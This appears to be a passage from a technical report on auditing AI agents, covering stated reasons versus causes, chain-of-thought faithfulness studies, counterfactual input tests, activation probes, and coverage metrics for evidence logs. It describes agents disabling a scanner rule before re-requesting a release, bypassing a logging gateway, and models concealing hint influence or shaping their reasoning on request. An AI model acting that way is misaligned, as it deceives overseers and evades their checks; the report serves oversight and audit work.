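A log can contain every action an agent took and still not show why the agent took them. Suppose an organisation lets an agent approve minor releases, and the agent approves one with the comment "The security scan passed." A record of this decision may hold two things, and a reviewer usually wants a third:

- **The inputs** are everything the model received before it decided. Here they include the scan result, the review comments and a message from the head of product, who wants the release live tonight.
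- **The stated reason** is the sentence about the scan, along with any longer reasoning the model wrote first.
- **The cause** is whatever made the model approve the release. It could be the scan, the message or something else.

A harness can copy the agent's inputs and stated reason into the record, but a reviewer has to use experiments to infer what caused the decision. If the stated reason is "The security scan passed", a signature proves at most that the agent gave this reason, not that it caused the decision.

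The gateway's `reason_code` is easier to trust than a language model's stated reason because the gateway, unlike the model, applies a fixed rule. Anyone with the policy and the recorded facts can replay the decision.

### Two positions on recording the reasoning

Salfeld-Nebgen's gateway governs what the agent does and doesn't require it to explain its reasoning. The best argument for this is that an explanation can't change the facts that matter. Whether a release goes through should depend on whether it meets every condition, such as passing its tests, and not on how persuasively the agent explains it. Parties outside the model can vouch for each of these facts, but not for the model's reasons.

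Birkholz and colleagues, in their draft on agent conversations, want an agent's reasoning to be recorded and give it a separate type of entry. One of their goals is to let reviewers find reasoning that doesn't match the agent's actions. They also cite payment card industry guidance, which asks for logs that let an auditor follow an AI system's reasoning where possible.

A recorded reason helps most when every action looks acceptable by itself, as with the agent that switched off the scanner's strictest rule before requesting the release again. If the agent had written "The scan will block this, so I'll turn the rule off first", a reviewer would have known immediately that the steps were connected. Salfeld-Nebgen concedes that his design doesn't stop an agent that requests a permitted action for the wrong reason. He compares such an agent to a physician who writes a valid prescription for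 an illegitimate purpose.

A defender of his approach could reply that the agent might just as well have written "Routine scanner maintenance." In the August 2026 version of their draft, Birkholz and colleagues accept that visible reasoning may differ from the reasoning that produced the actions. Storing visible reasoning is also risky, because it can contain sensitive guesses about people, for instance about a user's health.

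The other side can reasonably reply that attested facts are enough only if the organisation can write down its conditions in advance. No attester can sign a statement that one job applicant is more promising than another. For a decision like that, a reviewer may have only the inputs and the reasoning.

The gateway can decide on attested facts alone, while the harness keeps the agent's reasoning as a lead for investigators. An incriminating sentence in that reasoning deserves more weight than an innocent one, since an agent seeking approval has little to gain from incriminating itself. The more often models leave out what influenced them, the less a reviewer can rely on the innocent sentences.

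### How often the reasoning mentions what mattered

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects the computation behind the answer. The usual test adds a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

The rate at which models acknowledge relying on a hint varies a lot between studies. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models did so less than 20% of the time. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a much higher rate in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*. They gave DeepSeek-14B, an open-weight model, 398 multiple-choice questions and added a claim that an expert endorsed a particular wrong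 option. The model chose that option 112 times, including 48 cases where it had answered correctly without the claim. In one of these, it changed its answer about a speech by Pope Urban II from pilgrimages to trade routes after the claim cited a "Stanford professor".

In a selected set of about 30 cases, 73% of the reasoning texts mentioned the expert. This set is small, and the models and hints differ from those in the 2025 study, so the two figures don't show that models now disclose hints more often. A text can also mention the expert without disclosing the expert's influence. The model could write "The professor says C, but let me check" and then choose C because of the professor, and the text would still count as a mention.

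A false explanation can look like careful work. In an example from *CRoS* (2026), a study of training methods for more faithful reasoning, seven models first gave the correct next number in a sequence, 1, and then switched to 0, the answer suggested by a hint. Most constructed a justification for 0 without mentioning the hint. In another example, a model wrote 15 × 0.25 × 0.0625, which equals 0.234375, but reported the result as 0.24609375, the hinted answer. A reviewer who didn't redo the multiplication would see a calculation that seems to explain the answer.

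#### Results for a current model

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes similar tests on a much stronger model. In some of them, OpenAI changed something in the model's input, and a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had to judge from Astra's reasoning whether the change had influenced the answer. Across all the tests, Astra's reasoning was less informative than its predecessor's at most reasoning lengths, mainly because Astra wrote less and more often wrote nothing or almost nothing.

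In two tests, the changed input shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave "an independent-looking rationale" that didn't reveal the influence, even when Astra wrote at length. In one of these tests, on patients' opinions in health questions, Astra's final answers acknowledged the added information more often than its predecessor's did. A record should therefore keep both the reasoning and the final answer, since either may mention an influence that the other omits.

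OpenAI also tested whether models can shape their reasoning on request, for example by avoiding certain words. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When told not to think about a history question, Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk in its reasoning and still answered correctly. An operator who controls the instructions may therefore influence the recorded reasoning without altering the log.

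The reasoning is still useful despite these results. In OpenAI's tests, monitors with access to it did substantially better than monitors given only actions and final answers.

#### When the task requires reasoning

Written reasoning should be more reliable if the model can't solve the task without it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites studies that support this, and another that found models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. The agent probably needs little written reasoning to approve a release after reading a one-line scan result, so its comment is less reliable. But *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found that reasoning can hide important influences even on tasks that require it, though only for harmless behaviours and models with up to 31 billion parameters.

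Readers can also misjudge a recorded reason. Language models overrated their evidence in the earlier log experiments, and Li and colleagues found a similar problem when they had three OpenAI models judge 59 security analyses by DeepSeek-14B as correct, partially correct or incorrect. Although the judges had the code, the reasoning and the reference answer, their majority verdict was right only 42% of the time. Calling every analysis correct would have been right 53% of the time. In one case, all three accepted a confident account of a memory error that couldn't happen. An operator who plans to have a model look for mismatches between reasoning and actions should first test it on cases with known answers.

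### What providers disclose

The text in a record's reasoning field may not be what the model wrote, because some providers release a summary instead. Li and colleagues point out that a summary can remove hesitation and self-correction and make the reasoning seem more coherent than it was. Other providers encrypt the reasoning. The format by Birkholz and colleagues has a field for the encrypted text, but an auditor can read that text only if the provider cooperates. With an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek-14B, the operator can record the original text.

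Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, compared what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026:

| Subject | What the companies disclose |
| --- | --- |
| Original reasoning and model architecture | All three give outsiders partial access |
| Faithfulness | Anthropic and OpenAI publish results from different tests; Google DeepMind doesn't report them regularly in its safety reports |
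| Benefit of reading the reasoning | All three compare monitors with and without it |

Companies withhold the original text mainly because competitors could train their own models on it and because it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Davies and Bearman accept both reasons and recommend giving access only to qualified outsiders, such as governments and accredited researchers. Several developers have already given METR original reasoning under agreed terms for a pilot risk assessment.

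An ordinary customer's auditor has no such agreement, so the record should at least state whether the reasoning field contains original text, a summary or encrypted text. Otherwise, a reviewer who sees no doubts in the field might conclude that the model had none, when in fact the summary omitted them.

### Testing a reason by changing the input

A reviewer can test a stated reason without relying on the reasoning text. The reviewer restores the recorded inputs, replaces the real deployment tool with a dummy, and reruns the agent with only the scan result changed, from pass to fail. If the passing scan made the agent approve the release, the agent should now refuse.

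Suppose the agent approves 49 of 50 times with the scan passed and 47 of 50 times with the scan failed. These numbers, like the others in this example, are assumed. The effect of the scan is

49/50 − 47/50 = 98% − 94% = 4 percentage points

If the scan had been decisive, approvals would have dropped to almost none. The 4-point drop could be due to chance. There were four refusals in 100 runs, and if the scan had no effect, they would split 3 to 1 or more unevenly about 62% of the time. The 95% interval for the effect is roughly −5 to +14 points. The scan may have had a small influence, but it was not the main reason for these approvals.

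The reviewer needs many runs because the model chooses its words with some randomness. At these rates, a reviewer who ran each version only once would have about a 6% chance of seeing an approval with the passed scan and a refusal with the failed one. That reviewer might conclude that the scan decided everything. Small effects need even more runs, and reliably detecting a true difference between 98% and 94% would take several hundred runs of each version.

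The next step is to find out what did matter. Here the reviewer repeats both versions without the message from the head of product:

| | Scan passed | Scan failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With the message | 49 of 50 approved | 47 of 50 approved |
| Without the message | 45 of 50 approved | 4 of 50 approved |

Without the message, the scan makes a difference of 82 points. So the agent uses scan results, but largely ignores them when someone senior wants the release tonight. "The security scan passed" would be a fair explanation of an approval made without the message, but it is a poor explanation of this one, even though the sentence and the scan result are the same in both cases. A reviewer who had tested only one row would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

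*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) describes this kind of failure as a shortcut. In faithful reasoning, the prompt P influences the answer A through the written reasoning C:

P → C → A

If the message changes the approval while the reasoning discusses only the scan, its influence has gone directly from P to A.

#### What the test can miss

The same fact may appear twice in the inputs. If a reviewer also commented that the scan was clean, the agent might rely on that comment when the scan result changes, so the test has to change both.

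The test also describes how this version of the agent tends to behave with these inputs, but doesn't prove what happened in the run that approved the release. It requires the full inputs, not only their hashes, and the same model, which the provider may have retired by the time of a dispute. An organisation could instead run such tests before it deploys each version of an agent and have an outside tester sign the results. A later reviewer would then know how much the scan usually mattered to that version.

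Changing the inputs doesn't show whether the written reasoning did any work. Davies and Bearman distinguish three kinds of unfaithful reasoning, each with its own test:

| What goes wrong | How to test for it |
| --- | --- |
| The model settles on an answer first and then writes a justification | Change an input that influences the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it |
| The model needs to write something in order to compute, but the words don't describe the computation | Alter or remove parts of the reasoning and check whether performance drops as expected |
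| The exact wording carries a hidden message | Reword the reasoning without changing its meaning and check whether performance drops |

A good result on one test is weak evidence of a good result on the other two, so a record in which an agent's reasoning is marked "verified" should include which test was used.

### Evidence from inside the model

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes from Astra's results that auditing needs methods beyond examining the chain of thought. One option is to examine the activations, the numbers a model computes between input and output. A small program called a probe learns to predict something from them, such as whether a hint will affect the answer.

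*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) reports that probes reading a model's activations before it had written any reasoning predicted its use of hints as accurately as a language model that read the whole text. Probes that read the activations after the reasoning were more accurate than that language model. A probe could therefore add evidence to a record even if the reasoning is empty or secret.

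Probes are easy to overinterpret, though. Li and colleagues trained probes to detect whether DeepSeek-14B's reasoning contained certain steps of a security analysis, such as identifying a vulnerability. The probes did well, but so did simple programs that read only the text. The researchers recorded the activations while the model had the reasoning in its input, so the probes may have detected what the model was reading rather than how it had reached its answer.

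To test whether the pattern found by one probe affected the model's verdict, the researchers suppressed it. The verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random patterns. The pattern probably had some influence, but the margin over random patterns is small (p = 0.051).

Attribution methods try to locate the part of the computation that produced an answer. Li and colleagues used activation patching on the questions with the false expert claim:

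1. Run the model without the claim and save its activations.
2. Run it with the claim, but replace the activations at one place with the saved ones.
3. Measure how far this moves the model back towards its original answer.

Let m be the model's preference for the correct answer over the hinted one. The restored share is

R = (m_patched − m_hinted) / (m_clean − m_hinted)

For example, if m is 4 without the claim, −2 with it and 1 after patching, then R = (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5, so the patch undid half of the claim's effect. The researchers ran seven such tests and did not find any small part of the model that reliably carried the expert's influence. The influence may be spread across the model, or the methods may be too weak to find it. Either way, the results don't justify including a `cause` field in the record.

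A probe score is more realistic, provided it is recorded as a measurement. The record should identify the probe and the model version, and give the probe's error rates on cases it wasn't trained on. Only someone with access to the model's internals can compute the score, so for most commercial models the provider would have to sign it, and customers would have to trust the provider's measurement.

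The error rates matter because improper influence may be rare. Suppose pressure from a senior employee sways 50 of 1,000 approvals, and a probe detects 90% of these but also flags 10% of the others. It flags 45 approvals correctly and 95 wrongly, so about two in three flags are false alarms. The flags are accurate enough for choosing which approvals to test with changed inputs, but not for concluding that a particular approval was improper.

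## Defining and counting coverage

Coverage is the share of governed actions that have evidence of a stated quality. The denominator, the total number of governed actions, is harder to get right than the numerator because it can't be counted from the evidence records alone. If an agent took 1,000 governed actions and its harness recorded 950, all with evidence of the stated quality, coverage is 95%, but someone who counts only the records will calculate 100%.

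Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, writes the ratio as

C = M / N_expected

Coverage is C = M / N_expected, where N_expected is the number of events that should have left a record and M is the number of those events with at least one validated record. Several records of the same event count once. N_expected has to come from a source other than the records, such as a workflow that requires one approval per release. Even then, C = 1 shows only that every expected event has a validated record. If nobody expected the agent to find a deployment password and use it, that deployment is counted in neither M nor N_expected.

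### Which actions count

A company can't list its agent's future actions, but it can set a rule in advance for which ones must be accounted for. Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, call this rule the designation, D. Their paper is mainly about proving that published results came from real computations, but one section extends the idea to agents. D is a predicate, where D(x) = 1 if action x must be accounted for and D(x) = 0 if not. Every action with D(x) = 1 needs an entry that establishes which agent performed it, its inputs and outputs, and its place in the order of events.

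For a software company, D might select any change to the version that customers use, any grant of access to customer data and any payment. If D instead selects calls to the tool `deploy_to_production`, an agent that deploys by running the script `make release` takes no designated action, and coverage stays at 100%. "Any change to the version that customers use" includes both routes, but the harness may not recognise such a change from the command alone, so somebody has to check the deployment system's own list.

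The denominator, D, also shouldn't depend on the agent's judgement. If the rule selects "high-risk payments" and the agent assigns the risk level, the agent can shrink D by labelling a payment as routine.

The denominator for coverage should also include refusals. Brömme would require records for events including approvals, rejected approvals, privileged tool calls, access to external systems and policy exceptions. Others, such as unusual messages between agents, would get a record only if they seem risky. Those records can help an investigator, but they can count towards coverage only if a rule set in advance which events needed one.

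#### Who may change the list

In Keita and Homan's system, K-Veritas, a server signs D before the agent's session starts, and the hash chain begins with that signed statement. The operator therefore can't remove embarrassing actions from the list after seeing what the agent did. A hook where the agent calls its tools commits each designated action to the record before the action takes effect. Keita and Homan conclude that the guarantee is "exactly as broad as D", which is true only if no designated action can avoid the hook.

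This arrangement doesn't stop the operator from choosing a narrower D for the next session, and Keita and Homan don't say who should choose it. Nian and colleagues leave the choice to each deployment but define the set of relevant actions independently of the policies. Defining the set independently is sensible because a company could otherwise remove payments from the denominator by deleting its payment policy. Brömme wants the expected events to come from an independently defined, versioned document, and puts evidence and audit under different managers from the agents' daily operation.

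In one reasonable arrangement, the team that runs the agent would propose changes to D and a risk or audit team would approve them. Each change would get its own entry in the evidence chain and apply only to later actions. If the same person does both jobs, as may happen in a small company, a customer could at least keep a copy of each version of D.

### Six measures

A record can exist and still be useless, so one fraction is not enough. Nian and colleagues define several measures, which they apply to "policy-relevant" actions, roughly the governed actions of this report:

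| Measure | Formula |
| --- | --- |
| Action coverage rate (ACR) | Governed actions with at least one recorded field ÷ all governed actions |
| Record fidelity (RF) | For each recorded action, needed fields present ÷ needed fields; then the average over recorded actions |
| Lifecycle phase coverage (LPC) | Phases of the run that the record shows ÷ phases that occurred |
| Gap burden (GB) | Total length of the phases that the record doesn't show, in steps or in time |
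| Policy decidability rate (SPDR) | Policies that a reviewer can decide from the record ÷ all policies |
| Attribution completeness (AC) | Governed actions with a complete chain of responsibility ÷ all governed actions |

#### Coverage and fidelity on a small log

Let S be the set of governed actions and S_cov the subset with at least one recorded field. For an action s, let N(s) be the fields a reviewer needs to reconstruct its effect, and R(s) the fields that the record preserves. Vertical bars give the size of a set. Then

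ACR = |S_cov| / |S|

RF = (1 / |S_cov|) × Σ |N(s) ∩ R(s)| / |N(s)|

where the sum runs over the actions in S_cov.

Suppose an agent made four releases, and a reviewer needs five fields for each: the tool, the service, the version, the share of traffic and the outcome.

| Release | Needed fields in the log | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checkout | All five | 1.0 |
| Search | Tool, service, version | 0.6 |
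| Login | Tool | 0.2 |
| Payments | No entry | – |

Three of the four releases have an entry, so ACR = 3/4 = 0.75. The average share over those three is RF = (1.0 + 0.6 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.6.

Now suppose a different log has an entry for each of the four releases. Three entries contain only a time and the words "tool call", and the fourth also names the tool. Every release has some recorded field, so ACR = 4/4 = 1. Only one of the 20 needed fields is present, so RF = (0.2 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.05. A company with this log can truthfully report that it recorded 100% of its agent's releases, although nobody could tell from the log which versions went live.

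Fidelity is just as easy to misuse. If someone deletes the poor entry for the login release from the first log, RF rises from 0.6 to 0.8 because the average now includes only the two better entries, while ACR falls from 0.75 to 0.5. Multiplying the two measures prevents this, because the product is the average share of needed fields over all governed actions, including those with no entry. In this example, the deletion lowers the product from 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45 to 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40.

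RF also gives every field the same weight. If every record in a log lacks the version but has the other four fields, RF is still 0.8, even though the log doesn't identify any release.

#### Phases, policies and responsibility

Suppose the agent that switched off the scanner's strictest rule went through five phases: a refused request (1 step), a change to the scanner (3 steps), a second request (1 step), an approval (1 step) and the deployment (2 steps). If the log leaves out the change to the scanner, LPC = 4/5 = 0.8 and GB = 3 steps. Both measures are necessary because a log with an LPC of 0.9 might lack a phase of one step or of a thousand. Neither measure accounts for the importance of the missing phase, which in this example mattered most.

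For decidability, suppose the company has four rules about releases, and two of them depend on approvals. If the log has no field for approvals, only the other two rules can be decided, so SPDR = 2/4 = 0.5. Adding six rules that are trivial to check would raise SPDR to 8/10 = 0.8 without improving the log. Publishing the list of undecidable rules is more useful than publishing the rate.

Attribution completeness (AC) counts only complete chains, so a log that always traces a release back through every program but never identifies the employee who set the task has AC = 0. Nian and colleagues therefore also measure the average length of the chain a reviewer can recover.

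#### What the formulas need from outside the log

Only RF and SPDR can be calculated from the log and a written specification alone. ACR, LPC, GB and AC compare the log with what the agent did, so calculating them requires another account of the run. Nian and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. Their phase measure can't by itself distinguish a phase that never happened from one that went unrecorded, and they suggest that systems may have to mark the start and end of each phase.

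If an agent took no governed actions, ACR and RF are both 1 by convention. This makes sense for a quiet weekend, but a company that designates no actions as governed gets the same perfect scores. A coverage report should therefore always give the counts as well as the ratios.

Nian and colleagues call a run auditable if all six measures and the strength of the log's protection against changes meet thresholds that each deployment sets for itself. They acknowledge that they give no guidance on where to set these thresholds. A company that sets every threshold at 0.5 can call its agent auditable, so a customer should ask for the thresholds before relying much on that label.

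### One month of actions

Suppose a company reports that its agent took 1,000 governed actions in one month. It got this number by combining two lists: the 950 actions recorded in its evidence chain, and the 950 actions by the agent in the logs of second writers, such as its bank and hosting provider. The lists have 900 actions in common, so together they contain 950 + 950 − 900 = 1,000 different actions. Any action missing from both lists isn't counted.

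| Actions | Share of 1,000 | Claim that the figure supports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 950 have an evidence record | 95% | "We have some record of 95% of the governed actions we know about" |
| 930 have a record with a valid signature | 93% | "Nobody without the signing key has changed these records since we signed them" |
| 900 have a record that matches a second writer's | 90% | "Another party's log agrees that these actions took place" |
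| 840 have a record with every field the policy needs | 84% | "A reviewer can decide whether these actions met the policy" |

The figures assume that each group lies entirely within the one above it. If the groups overlapped differently, fewer actions could have all four qualities. Of the 950 records, 20 lack a valid signature, 50 lack a match and 110 lack a field. If no record had more than one of these faults, only 950 − 180 = 770 would have none. The company should therefore count the actions that pass every test rather than leave readers to infer the number from the smallest row.

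#### Fifty on each side

The 50 actions that appear only in the second writers' logs contradict the common claim that "every external action is logged". Zhao requires that claim to be supported by a comparison, in both directions, with an independent record that every relevant action must reach. The company should drop the word "every" and investigate the 50 actions.

The 50 records without a match also need an explanation. Some may be refusals, which a bank would never see because no payment reached it. Others could be invented entries, which would change the denominator. If 10 of the 50 actions never happened, the true figure would be 940 recorded actions out of 990, or 94.9%.

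A match also confirms only the fields that were compared. If the company compared dates and amounts but not recipients, the 900 matches don't show where the money went.

#### Signed records and the word "tamper-proof"

The 930 valid signatures don't support a claim that the log is tamper-proof, and Zhao thinks no evidence could. Signatures and an outside checkpoint can reveal tampering with a record but can't prevent it. The 20 invalid signatures might be the result of tampering or of something ordinary, such as an accented letter in a name.

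#### Complete records and compliance

The 84% in the last row is the share of actions a reviewer can judge, not the share that complied. Suppose the reviewer finds that 830 of those 840 actions complied with the policy and 10 violated it. The other 160 can't be judged, so the true compliance rate is between 830/1,000 = 83%, if all 160 were violations, and 990/1,000 = 99%, if none were.

A company might prefer to report 830/840 = 98.8%, but that figure assumes that the 160 actions nobody could judge complied at the same rate as the others. An action without a proper record may well be more likely to be a violation, since the same shortcut can bypass both the approval and the log. Under Zhao's rules for verdicts, the 10 violations contradict the claim that every action met the policy. The evidence supports the claim that at least 80% complied, but leaves the claim that at least 95% complied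 undecidable.

Changing the denominator at each step can hide the losses as well:

- 950 of 1,000 governed actions recorded: 95.0%
- 930 of 950 records with a valid signature: 97.9%
- 900 of 930 signed records matched: 96.8%
- 840 of 900 matched records complete: 93.3%

Every figure is above 93%, but their product is 84%. Definitions of coverage can also differ without any intent to mislead. For example, the month's ACR is 0.95, but Brömme's C would be 0.93 if a "validated" record is one with a valid signature.

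### Comparing receipts with a database's counters

In the one-month worked example, the matches were assumed. For agents that read databases, *Transformation Evidence and Coverage Reconciliation for Auditable Data Disclosure* (Doğru, 2026) describes how to compare a gateway's receipts with a second account that consists only of counters.

Many databases count how often they run each pattern of query, where a pattern is the query without its specific values. "Find order 17" and "find order 18" have the same pattern. Doğru's procedure compares these counts over a period called a window:

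1. Save the database's counters at the start and at the end of the window.
2. Confirm that both snapshots come from the same source and that no counter has fallen. If one has, somebody reset or altered the counters, and the whole window is invalid.
3. For each pattern whose count rose, work out which tables it touches.
4. Look for receipts in the window that name those tables.
5. Give every item one of five outcomes.

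The rule about falling counters is strict so that an attacker who resets them to hide a query gets an error instead of a clean report. Here is a made-up two-hour window with all five outcomes:

| Item | Rise in counter | Receipts in the window | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reads of `orders` | 36 | 12 | Matched |
| Reads of `salaries` | 1 | 0 | Observed without receipt |
| A receipt for `refunds` | 0 | 1 | Receipted without observation |
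| Database housekeeping | 60 | 0 | Excluded |
| A pattern whose tables the program can't determine | 2 | Unknown | Indeterminate |

The read of `salaries` is the most worrying item, but Doğru rules out calling it a breach. An agent may have bypassed the gateway, the gateway may have failed to save a receipt, or the counters may include another program's queries. The receipt for `refunds` could describe a read that never happened, or the counter may have risen just outside the window.

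#### Why calls and records don't match one to one

The 36 reads of `orders` have only 12 receipts, but this may not be an error. When an agent asks for an order, the software between the gateway and the database may turn that request into three queries. A rule of one receipt per query would then report 24 missing receipts, even though each request needs only one.

The gateway can't measure how many queries each request causes, because other software produces them. The operator has to declare the expected number in a document called a mapping profile, and the result includes the profile's hash. If the operator declares nothing, the affected items are indeterminate. Doğru doesn't allow a default of one, since the resulting errors would look like findings.

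This flexibility makes the match weak. One receipt that names `orders` can account for any number of other queries on `orders` in the same window. An agent that reads the table once through the gateway and then bypasses it for a thousand more reads could still get "matched", unless the profile sets a limit that the comparison enforces. The procedure therefore couldn't produce the 900 matches in the worked month, which require an identifier for each action in both logs, such as a payment number. Early releases of Doğru's tool labelled a clean result "covered", but Doğru dropped the word after a reviewer objected that it was too strong.

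Doğru also forbids coverage percentages that include indeterminate items. Counting them as matched would favor the operator, and counting them as missing would accuse it without evidence. The result instead gives the number of items with each outcome.

The operator also writes the exclusion rules, so the result has to include the number of items each rule removed. A reader can then confirm that the housekeeping rule was in the profile, but not that it was fair, because a rule that hides reads of `salaries` would pass the same check.

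#### The three-second accusation

The database timestamps the snapshots and the gateway timestamps the receipts, so whether a receipt falls inside the window depends on two clocks. Suppose the window runs from 20:00 to 22:00 and the gateway's clock is a few seconds slow. An agent reads the table `customers` just after 20:00 by the database's clock, but the gateway timestamps the receipt 19:59:57, so the receipt falls outside the window.

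In one such case, an early version of Doğru's tool wrongly reported that someone had bypassed the gateway. It had ignored a receipt that was three seconds outside a two-hour window, and so found activity without a receipt. Walter Hawkins, who reviewed the tool, discovered the error. He noted that timing differences of less than a second are more dangerous, because readers are less likely to suspect the clocks and more likely to believe the accusation.

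Doğru changed the rule so that an item is indeterminate if its only receipt falls outside the window. This caused the opposite problem in a later test, where a receipt from the previous day named the same table as a query that had no receipt. The tool classed the query as indeterminate and gave the edge of the window as a possible explanation, although the receipt was 23 hours away. The tool no longer gives that explanation when the gap is longer than the window, but it still classes the item as indeterminate.

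The operator can resolve such cases by declaring how far apart the clocks may be. With a declared limit of five seconds, the receipt from the previous day can no longer account for the query, so the outcome is "observed without receipt". A receipt three seconds outside the window still leaves the item indeterminate, because a declaration can't turn it into a match. A customer should insist on a declared limit, since without one the operator gets more indeterminate items and fewer accusations.

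The comparison also depends on who runs the two systems. If one company operates both the gateway and the database, its administrators can suppress the counters. They could also delete the latest receipts, and only an outside checkpoint or a total the signer had sealed for the whole set would reveal the deletion.

### Accounting for everything left out

A coverage figure of "840 of 1,000" doesn't tell a reviewer what happened to the other 160 actions. *The Coverage Attestation Profile (CAP-1)* (Hillier, 2026) proposes a format that doesn't accept an unexplained remainder. The format is for examinations in general, such as a forensic search, where the finding "this message is not present" reads the same whether the examiner searched everything or hardly looked.

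#### A denominator with a basis

A CAP-1 document has to state how its producer arrived at the number of eligible units, which can be records, pages, time periods or anything else countable. There are three permitted answers:

- **Catalogue:** the number comes from an outside list with versions, and the document includes the list's hash.
- **Enumeration:** the producer counted the units directly and describes the method, because the method determines what the count could have missed.
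- **Declared:** the producer simply asserts the number.

The 1,000 actions in the worked month are an enumeration. The method would be "all actions in our evidence chain or in our second writers' logs", so a careful reader could infer that an action in neither place was never counted. Hillier allows a declared number, but the producer has to label it as declared.

#### No pooling

Each population gets its own denominator and its own accounting, and the producer may not add them together. To understand why, suppose the 1,000 actions were 970 routine access requests and 30 production releases, and 20 of the 50 unrecorded actions were releases:

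| Population | Governed actions | Recorded | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access requests | 970 | 940 | 96.9% |
| Releases | 30 | 10 | 33.3% |
| Both together | 1,000 | 950 | 95.0% |

The pooled figure looks fine because access requests far outnumber releases, two thirds of which have no record. But the rule lets the producer decide what counts as one population, so a company could still count all "agent actions" together and hide the missing release records. Customers have to ask for separate figures for the kinds of action that matter to them.

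#### A named reason for every gap

The document lists every unexamined unit by name, with one of eight fixed reasons. The examined units and the listed ones must add up to the eligible number. Hillier excludes reasons in free text because nobody could add them up across reports. For an auditor who checks releases against the two-reviewer rule, the reasons could look like this:

| Reason | Example |
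| --- | --- |
| `not_applicable` | The rule doesn't apply to automatic rollbacks |
| `disabled_by_policy` | The auditor decided not to check releases to the test environment |
| `out_of_scope` | The contract doesn't let the auditor look at payroll software |
| `unsupported_input` | The checking program can't read this type of record |
| `unavailable` | The checking program couldn't start because its licence had expired |
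| `resource_exhausted` | The check ran out of memory |
| `failed` | The check crashed |
| `withheld` | The auditor checked the release but isn't disclosing the result |

A withheld result needs a hash of the hidden material, since otherwise it would look the same as a gap. If any check failed, ran out of resources or couldn't start, the producer must not mark the examination as complete and must state what verdict a reader can still rely on. A claim that something was absent must name the population it applies to. For example, "no release lacked approval" is not acceptable by itself, but "no release lacked approval among the 10 we examined" could be.

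The payment card industry has had similar rules since 2006. It requires approved security scanners to declare a denominator, list what was out of scope and report an incomplete scan as inconclusive instead of clean. Most of Hillier's eight reasons refine categories from a format for checking computer settings that the US standards institute NIST published in 2012. That format uses one value, "error", for both a crash and a lack of resources.

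The eight reasons fit missing evidence records less well, because they explain why a check didn't happen, not why a record doesn't exist. For the 50 unrecorded actions in the worked month, the closest is probably `unavailable`, since the auditor had nothing to check. Using it would at least prevent the auditor from calling the examination complete, but it wouldn't distinguish an action that bypassed the gateway from one whose record was lost in a crash. A report on agents should record that difference separately.

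### How much weight the two drafts can bear

Both proposals are individual Internet-Drafts from small companies. Doğru works for VERAX Teknoloji in Türkiye. The only implementation of Doğru's draft is Doğru's own gateway, Conarium, which has run at one site since July 2026. Hillier's company is Certisyn, in the United States. Three programs that check CAP-1 documents agree on all 15 test cases, but Hillier wrote all three. Both drafts expire in February 2027.

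A patent may also affect companies that want to adopt CAP-1. Certisyn (2026) told the IETF on 1 September that it was preparing an application concerning the rules for withheld results and for hashes of catalogues. It had not yet filed the application or announced any licence terms.

A document that conforms to either draft can still be false. Hillier states that conformance establishes "internal consistency, not truthfulness", and a result under Doğru's draft is never stronger than the operator's declarations. If the company in the worked month omitted the 20 unrecorded releases from its count, it could report 10 eligible releases, 10 examined and none left out, and the document would pass every check in CAP-1. A customer with the hosting provider's own list of 30 releases would notice the omission.

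## Following coverage over time

A company that reports 95% coverage for May and 97% for June may have improved its record-keeping, or it may have counted differently. The two figures are comparable only if the window, the deadline for late records and the list of governed actions stayed the same, or if the company recalculated May after changing any of them.

### What makes two months comparable

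Each action has to be counted in exactly one month. If the gateway allows a release at 23:58 on 31 May and the deployment finishes at 00:03 on 1 June, the release counts toward May if the company uses decision time and June if it uses completion time. Either rule works if the company applies it consistently. The time should come from a second writer's clock where possible, since an action the agent failed to record has no time in the agent's own chain.

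Late records can make coverage appear to fall when it hasn't. Suppose 940 of May's 1,000 governed actions have a record at the end of the month, 955 a week later and 970 by August. If the company keeps updating May's figure, its August report will compare 97% for May, whose records have had months to arrive, with a figure for July taken after only a week. July will look worse even if nothing changed. The company can avoid this by fixing each month's figure at the same age, for example seven days after the month ends, and publishing later arrivals separately. Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for website certificates, has a similar deadline. *Merkle Tree Certificate Post-Quantum PKI for Kubernetes and Cloud-Native 5G/B5G Core* (2026) explains that each log has a declared maximum delay for adding a certificate it has accepted, and auditors check that the log meets it.

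A record that the gateway signed in May but delivered in June is better evidence than one reconstructed in June from the bank's list, so a report should count the two separately.

The list of governed actions will change as agents get new tools. Suppose the company adds database exports in June, and half of that month's 200 exports have a record:

| June, counted by | Recorded | Governed | Coverage |
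| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The old list | 950 | 1,000 | 95.0% |
| The new list | 1,050 | 1,200 | 87.5% |

The company should publish both rows, each with the version of its list. If the database kept logs of earlier exports, the company can recalculate earlier months using the new list and show the restated series next to the original. Without such logs, the new series has to start in June. Subtracting 7.5 points from every earlier month would be a guess, because nobody knows how well the company recorded exports in the spring.

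### Separate figures and separate gaps

Even with a fixed list, the mix of actions changes from month to month. In this example with assumed numbers, the agent takes on a lot more routine work in the second month:

| | Low-risk actions | High-risk actions | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
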